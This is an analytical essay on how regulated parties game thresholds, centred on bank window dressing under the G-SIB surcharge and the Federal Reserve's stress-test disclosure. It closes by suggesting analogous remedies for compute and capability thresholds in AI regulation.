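In a hypothetical case, a regulator wants to approve only products whose quality is at least 10. Approval is worth 1 to the maker, and each point of faked quality costs 0.4, so faking up to 2.5 points is worthwhile. With a pass mark of 10, products with quality as low as 7.5 can pass. With a pass mark of 12.5, only products of at least 10 can. But the higher mark hurts honest makers whose products are between 10 and 12.5, because they now have to fake results to get the approval their products deserve.

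Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when a regulator can't set the mark high enough to make cheating unprofitable, it should approve some substandard products part of the time, so that their makers have less to gain from faking. They assume that the regulator knows roughly how much falsification costs and will stick to the test it announced, but few regulators can be sure of either.

### Banks that shrink in December

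Bank supervision is a good test of these ideas because the rule is public and the amounts are very large. Supervisors require global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure could damage the world's financial system, to hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors, scores each bank on its share of worldwide activity in 12 areas (13 since 2021). A bank that scores 130 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-adjusted assets. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 230 and again at 330.

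Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, note that ten of the original 12 indicators, with nearly 87% of the weight, used figures from the last day of the financial year. A bank with €1 trillion in risk-adjusted assets could therefore reduce its capital requirement by €5 billion if it cut its score from 235 to 229 for one night. Supervisors call this window dressing. The ECB (2023), the euro area's central bank, adds that the scores are relative, so one bank's cut affects the others. A bank that stays the same size may end up with a higher surcharge because its rivals shrank.

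Garcia and colleagues estimated quarter-end scores for 166 European Union banks from 2014 to 2020. The scores of the systemically important banks fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and a few fell by more than 70. Without the year-end drop, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher requirements, including three that would have joined the list. Together they avoided about €31 billion in capital requirements.

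Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because banks also pay taxes and levies based on year-end figures and their customers do less business in late December. Comparing banks with different amounts to gain from shrinking helps isolate the surcharge's effect. The average bank in the EU sample lost about 5 points, while the systemically important ones lost 12 points more than other banks that report to the Basel Committee. An earlier ECB study by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, also found an extra drop of around 12 points, with larger effects at banks that had more incentive to shrink. Some systemically important banks already faced a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score would save them nothing, and Garcia and colleagues found that these banks behaved like ordinary ones.

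The best evidence on cause comes from *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a Basel Committee working paper on 70 of the largest banks. It compares banks close to a step in the surcharge with banks further away, before and after the surcharge began in 2016. The two groups behaved much alike beforehand, but afterwards the banks near a step cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The paper attributes roughly €30 trillion of the year-end fall in derivatives, about half the total, to the surcharge. That figure is the face value on which banks calculate payments, and the amount they could lose is far smaller.

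Under a weighted score, the American banks subject to the capital surcharge cut derivatives, the item they would miss least. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, found that derivatives at these eight banks fell by 13.4% in the fourth quarter relative to 20 other large banks. None of the other 12 indicators they examined showed a statistically significant drop. Derivatives make up less than 7% of a bank's score, but a bank can reduce them without changing its market risk by cancelling contracts that offset each other and replacing them with a smaller one.

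### Averages and narrower steps

Averaging a bank's score over the year makes a brief cut nearly ineffective. Suppose a bank scores 240 for 360 days and 225 for the last five. Its year-end score of 225 is below the step at 230, but its daily average is 239.8. To bring that average below 230, it would have to stay at 225 for 244 days, which would mean actually being a smaller bank for most of the year.

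Averaging is harder to game when it uses more measuring dates. If supervisors averaged four quarter-ends, the bank could get its 225 by shrinking for five days before each one, or only 20 days in total. With month-end figures, it would have to shrink for 60 days. Averaging could also fix the French five-year rule, under which one year below 50 employees restarts the count. An employer with 52 workers for four years and 49 in the fifth averages 51.4, so it would still be above the threshold despite the smaller year.

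The leverage ratio, a different bank rule that compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, offers a rough test of averaging. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end figures, while some other countries required daily averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Iñaki Aldasoro and others, which found that EU banks withdrew from the market for short-term secured loans at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues cite older American evidence that a move towards quarterly averages reversed much of the earlier window dressing. Berry and his co-authors note that one American indicator, short-term funding, was already a daily average. It showed no significant year-end drop, but neither did most of the indicators that weren't averages, so this is weak evidence that averaging works.

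The main drawback is paperwork, since banks would have to produce reliable figures for every day instead of one. The Basel Committee consulted on averaging in March 2024 and preferred daily figures to monthly or quarterly ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The committee had not finished that work by June 2026. In March 2026 the US Federal Reserve proposed using averages for indicators that it had measured on one date a year. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, industry groups asked it to average derivatives no more often than monthly. Daily figures would probably do the most good for derivatives, because banks cut them so heavily at year-end.

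The Federal Reserve also proposed to reduce the "cliff effects" between one surcharge and the next. Narrower steps do this, but they are less of a remedy than they appear. Compare a surcharge that rises by 0.5 percentage points every 100 points of score with one that rises by 0.1 every 20. A bank that can trim 15 points in December has a 15% chance of having a wide step within reach, and a 75% chance of having a narrow one. Its average saving is the same in both cases:

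0.15 × 0.5 = 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 percentage points

Narrower steps would replace a few large rewards for shrinking with many small ones. The banks closest to a step would have less reason to shrink, but most others would have more. Averaging reduces the reward for every bank, so the two changes make more sense together.

Neither was final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the new surcharge rules would be ready shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that the domestic surcharge was still higher than the Basel one for six American banks, and that the gap was the widest on record. The reforms could narrow that gap, which gives banks a reason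 to welcome them whatever their effect on window dressing.

### The secret stress test

The Federal Reserve long relied on secrecy for its annual stress test. It estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the result to set how much capital the bank must hold. It published the results and a general description of its models, but not enough detail for a bank to reproduce them.

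The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) gives three reasons for not disclosing the Fed's stress-test models in full. Banks that knew every detail could change their business to improve their results without reducing their risks. They might also crowd into the same favoured assets, so that one shock would hurt them all. And they might copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" that missed risks specific to each bank.

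A bank that can see the model behind a stress test can game it. The model might assume losses of 5% on every loan in some category, although half would really lose 2% and the other half 8%. A bank with $100 billion of these loans, evenly mixed, would lose $5 billion, as the model predicts. If the bank could see the model, it could replace the safer loans with more of the risky ones, which pay higher interest. The test would still show a loss of $5 billion, but the real loss would be $8 billion. A bank that can't see the model has less reason to try this, because the model might distinguish between the two kinds of loan.

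One commenter on the 2019 policy said that full disclosure had made an earlier stress test ineffective. That test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, and the government had to take control of both in 2008. This is a worrying precedent, though a test can fail for other reasons, such as assuming too mild a recession.

Secrecy also caused problems, some of which the Federal Reserve acknowledged. Outside experts couldn't find mistakes in models they hadn't seen, and a bank thinking of buying a portfolio of loans couldn't work out how much capital it would need. In 2019 the Federal Reserve compromised by publishing some important equations, along with estimated losses on groups of loans and on hypothetical portfolios.

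Banks wanted more transparency. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Bowman complained of "limited transparency", unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. In December 2024 several business groups sued, claiming that the secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The same month, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on major changes (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024).

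The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed in October to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models, and to invite comments on the scenarios every year. Governor Miran (2025) expected disclosure to increase trust and gradually improve the models. Governor Barr (2025), who cast the only vote against the proposal, predicted that banks would game the tests, which would become an "ossified exercise" that gave false comfort.

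Part of Barr's warning soon looked reasonable. While the public was still commenting on the models, the Federal Reserve moved to keep banks' capital buffers at their existing levels instead of updating them with the 2026 results. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called those levels outdated and said that public comment was making the tests stagnate. A bank that has studied a model gains more if the model stays the same, though a delay in the first year doesn't prove that the models will always be slow to change.

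The Federal Reserve's board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board will ask for comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, and the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. Averaging also slows the response to new risks. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 5%, its requirement reflects only 4% in the first year.

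Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. This may make gaming harder, because a bank that arranges its trades to do well in one shock may do badly in the other. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official whom 鲍 cites, would stop using stress tests to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use them flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less to gain from a good score, but supervisors would need another way to set the requirements.

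Nobody yet knows whether disclosure will lead to more gaming, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell how much there was before. Researchers can now look for gaming by checking whether banks buy more of the assets that the published models treat too leniently.

### Remedies for AI thresholds

| Remedy | Manoeuvre it blocks | Main cost | Where officials tried or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
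| Adding parts together | Splitting | Tracing which parts belong together | US cash deposits, training compute in California |
| Several measures | Redesign | New measures each time designers find a gap | AI chip exports |
| Gradual duties or narrower steps | Stopping just short of a line | Exact measurement at every size | Proposed US bank surcharges |
| Averaging over time | Temporary shrinking | More reporting, slower response | Bank leverage ratios |
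| Secret or random elements | Aiming at a known line or model | Unequal treatment, little outside scrutiny | US stress tests |
| Anti-avoidance rule | Arrangements made to avoid the rule | Proving purpose, and harm to people with lawful motives | US ban on structuring |
| Official discretion | Manoeuvres nobody foresaw | Uncertainty and lobbying | EU designation of AI models, chip licences |
| Independent records | Misreporting | Collecting and checking the data | French headcounts |

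For legal thresholds on training compute, the obvious first step is to add runs together, as California and the EU already do. Averaging over time would serve no purpose, since the total can only rise. A random threshold would also be a poor fit, because developers must commit to an expensive run before it starts. Random checks of their compute records would be more useful. Legislators could also attach light duties to a low threshold and heavier ones to a higher threshold, so that developers would gain less by staying just below either. With so few models to examine, it is also practical to let officials designate dangerous ones below the threshold, provided they publish their reasons.

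*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the measure it uses. Bowman similarly wants fixed dollar thresholds for banks to be adjusted every five years. That schedule would be far too slow for AI. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, as it was in 2024, it would grow about a thousandfold between adjustments.

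Companies that set their own capability thresholds can't keep a test secret from themselves, so any useful secrecy has to come from outside auditors with private tests. But companies can act before a model clearly reaches the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. This resembles the stricter pass mark that Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend, except that an AI developer benefits from a low score instead of a high one. Acting early means some harmless models will get expensive safeguards. Averaging a model's test results would be a mistake here, because an attacker may need only one successful attempt.

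Incident reporting needs aggregation most, and a public body has to do it. Arnold and Llerena recommend duties that rise with severity, which would also make obligations increase more gradually instead of jumping at a single threshold. Random inspection of developers' test logs would miss most rare events. An inspector who read a random 1% of the logs that Anthropic searched would have had only about a 3% chance of seeing any of its three intrusions. Inspectors would do better to check how a company searches its own logs, and to plant a few known incidents to see whether the search finds them.
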